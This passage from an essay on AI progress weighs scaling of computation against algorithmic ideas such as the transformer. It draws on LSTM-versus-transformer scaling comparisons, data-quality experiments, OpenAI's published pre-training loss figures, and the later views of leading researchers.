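A small difference in scaling exponents eventually makes a large difference in the computation required. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−0.10 for a transformer and C^−0.08 for an LSTM. To match a transformer that uses computation C, the LSTM needs an amount proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25. The ratio of the LSTM's computation to the transformer's therefore grows as C^0.25. If the LSTM needs 10 times as much computation as the transformer in a small experiment, it needs over 300 times as much when the transformer's computation is a million times larger.

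The measured pattern was similar. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, it would need 352 times as much as an early transformer. Dividing computation between model size and data as Chinchilla did multiplied the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two factors, whose value depends on scale, made up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

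The test now gives different results for LSTMs and early transformers. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount for 2023, would do about as well as a modern model trained with 4 × 10¹⁸, which is less than the amount two bloggers used for single training runs in 2026. An early transformer trained with the same 1.3 × 10²² operations would match a modern model trained with about a tenth as many, a gap equal to less than two years of growth in training compute.

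The answer depends almost entirely on the transformer, which fits both descriptions. It was a new idea, descended from the attention mechanism of Bengio's laboratory, but most of its value appears only with a great deal of computation. The added computation would have produced much less progress without the transformer, which on its own would have been a useful improvement of less than tenfold. Because the two factors multiply each other's value, no division of the credit between them is uniquely correct, and the percentages in the table above depend on a convention.

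The extrapolation is very long. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and training runs in 2023 used about a million times as much computation as the small runs. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. But comparing the two by number of operations favors the LSTM. It has to read a passage one token at a time even in training, while a transformer can process all the tokens at once and make full use of thousands of chips. Given the same chips for the same number of months, an LSTM might not be able to complete the same amount of computation.

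Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress also depend on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built with the same methods. Their efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it does not rise at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because using experts reduces the compute needed by the same factor of about two at every size. An estimate based on LSTMs could therefore show rapid algorithmic progress in a period when nobody had invented a new method.

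Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a way to reduce this error. A company normally trains its new model with more computation than last year's, then compares that amount with what last year's methods would have needed to match the new model. Davidson proposes that it also train a model with the new methods at last year's scale and make the comparison there. In his invented example, the apparent gain falls from about 3 times to 2.5. He expects the correction to be small over a single year, but it could be very large over the decade that Ho and colleagues studied.

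### Better data

The two bloggers were Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), they took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using different pairings of the two, and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvements in data since 2019 helped as much as using 12 times more computation, and the improvements in models helped as much as using 3.7 times more. The two gains were largely independent, so new recipes helped about as much with old data as with new.

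The 2019 collection imitated GPT-2's method of selecting pages linked from Reddit. By 2025 the best public collections started from scrapes of the whole web and used a trained classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. The quantity of text probably mattered little here, because a run of this size needs about 6 billion tokens by Chinchilla's proportions, and the 2019 collection already had 9 billion.

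Choosing better web pages doesn't fit well into either side of the argument. It isn't what Sutton meant by using computation, though the classifier that picks them uses some, and it isn't much like the new principles of learning that LeCun or Hinton wanted.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Very large training runs tend to break down because the numbers inside the network explode or vanish, or because the chips run out of memory. Much of the research on models since 2019 has tried to prevent these failures, which makes large runs possible even though it doesn't make small ones more efficient. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. The factor of 12 may therefore shrink with scale, whereas the transformer's advantage seems to grow.

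### OpenAI's pre-training loss, 2022 to 2026

These measurements all stop before the largest recent models, whose makers rarely publish such figures. But on 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss figures for its base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most techniques in modern AI are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a network to predict a very large body of data. Although OpenAI believed in scale, his argument is close to LeCun's claim about the cake.

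*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on text from OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. It also reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the network gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^−0.99, or 37%. The probability is 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. These steps are larger than they look, because any decent model already predicts the easiest tokens in code with near certainty, so most of the improvement has to come from the hard ones.

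Pre-training loss barely changed for much of the period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 for general capability.

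That is strong evidence against the view that bigger pre-training explains everything. It is weaker evidence against the view that computation in general does, because reinforcement learning and long written reasoning also use a lot of computation, and companies increased both at around the same time. Progress sped up in that period on three of the four capability measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. It did not speed up on the fourth, a set of programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because companies hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks.

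In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss figures for OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. If a laboratory kept the same methods and multiplied its computation by the same factor each year, the loss would fall slightly less each year under a power law. So something must have changed in the computation, the methods or the measurement.

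The chart plots losses against dates, so it can't show whether an improvement came from a much bigger training run or a much better method. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wrote that he would still like to see the same losses plotted against training computation.

The most ordinary explanation involves both size and research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years while its research continued. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thought that once OpenAI had fixed its pre-training problems, it could use all that research together with the computing power it had accumulated. gw did not claim to know this was right, but thought it should be the default explanation unless someone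 had a better one.

By a rough calculation, the backlog of computation could have been large enough to account for the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 without any new methods. If the 2020 exponent of 0.050 applied to OpenAI's code, that drop would take about 37 times as much computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation budgets of notable models grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, or nearly 70 in three years. But the exponent may be quite different for code, and OpenAI did not publish how much computation it used.

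The measurement is a smaller worry. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that puts more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so the change may hide some progress around that time. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though the sample of code was small.

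Anthropic answered with its own curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but stressed that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Pachocki thought a rapid series of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027, so he apparently doesn't expect the next gains to come from larger budgets alone.

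### How the researchers judged it later

In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), the published form of their Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton granted that scaling up often improves deep learning dramatically. They noted that GPT-3 wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2. But they also saw "fundamental deficiencies of current deep learning that cannot be overcome by scaling alone".

Bengio and colleagues named three shortcomings of deep learning. First, supervised learning needed too many labels and reinforcement learning too many trials, while people learn from far less experience. Second, systems coped badly when conditions changed. Third, deep learning was good at perception and other System 1 tasks but had only begun to be used for System 2 tasks. As in 2015, they wanted neural networks to acquire these abilities without returning to hand-written rules. They listed Bengio's modular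 networks and the transformer among the first steps towards recombining old knowledge in new situations, so in 2021, at least, these doubters counted the transformer as a new idea.

Hinton, who had wanted to start again in 2017, later moved a long way towards the other side. In a May 2024 interview with Joel Hellermark, the founder of the software company Sana, he recalled that his former student Sutskever used to preach that making a network bigger would make it work better. Hinton had thought this "a bit of a cop-out" and expected to need new ideas as well. "It turns out Ilya was basically right," he said. He allowed that new ideas such as transformers had helped, but gave most of the credit to the scale of the data and the computation. On the question of definition, he treats the transformer as a help to scaling, not as what made scaling worthwhile.

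LeCun conceded much less. On the *Big Technology* podcast in March 2025, he said that simply scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. That November he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company, later named Advanced Machine Intelligence, that would continue his research on world models. He wanted systems that understand the physical world, keep a lasting memory, reason, and plan sequences of actions, nearly the same list he had given in 2016. He objects to enlarging models trained mainly to predict text, not to large networks in general.

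Bengio's judgement changed when reasoning models arrived. In March 2023, he and Edward Hu had proposed in the blog post *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* to separate a model of the world from a large network that learns to draw conclusions from it. The large network could train on as many questions as the world model could generate, so size would be useful even where real data was scarce. By November 2024, after OpenAI had released o1, he was writing in the *Financial Times* that AI might be close to human-level reasoning. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs, attributed recent gains mainly to new training techniques and more computation when models are used, rather than to larger models.

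Hassabis has been the least interested in choosing between scaling and new ideas. At an Axios event in December 2025, he said that laboratories must scale current systems as far as possible, because scaling would be at least a key component of a human-level system and might be all of it. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. The breakthroughs he had in mind include continual learning. Later that month, on Google DeepMind's podcast, he said that the laboratory put about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation.

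Sutskever's change of view was the most surprising, since nobody had argued for size earlier or more persistently. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he divided the recent history of AI into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Now, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main reason was that the models generalise far worse than people do, an argument the doubters of 2017 would have recognised. He also thought that scaling had attracted companies because it was a low-risk investment, and that it had crowded out other ideas.

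By then Sutskever was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, which had much less computing power than OpenAI or Google, so he had some stake in the claim that ideas matter more. He pointed out that the ImageNet network of 2012 ran on two GPUs and that the experiments in the transformer paper used no more than 64. Small experiments can clearly be enough to find an important idea. But the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the method it would replace.
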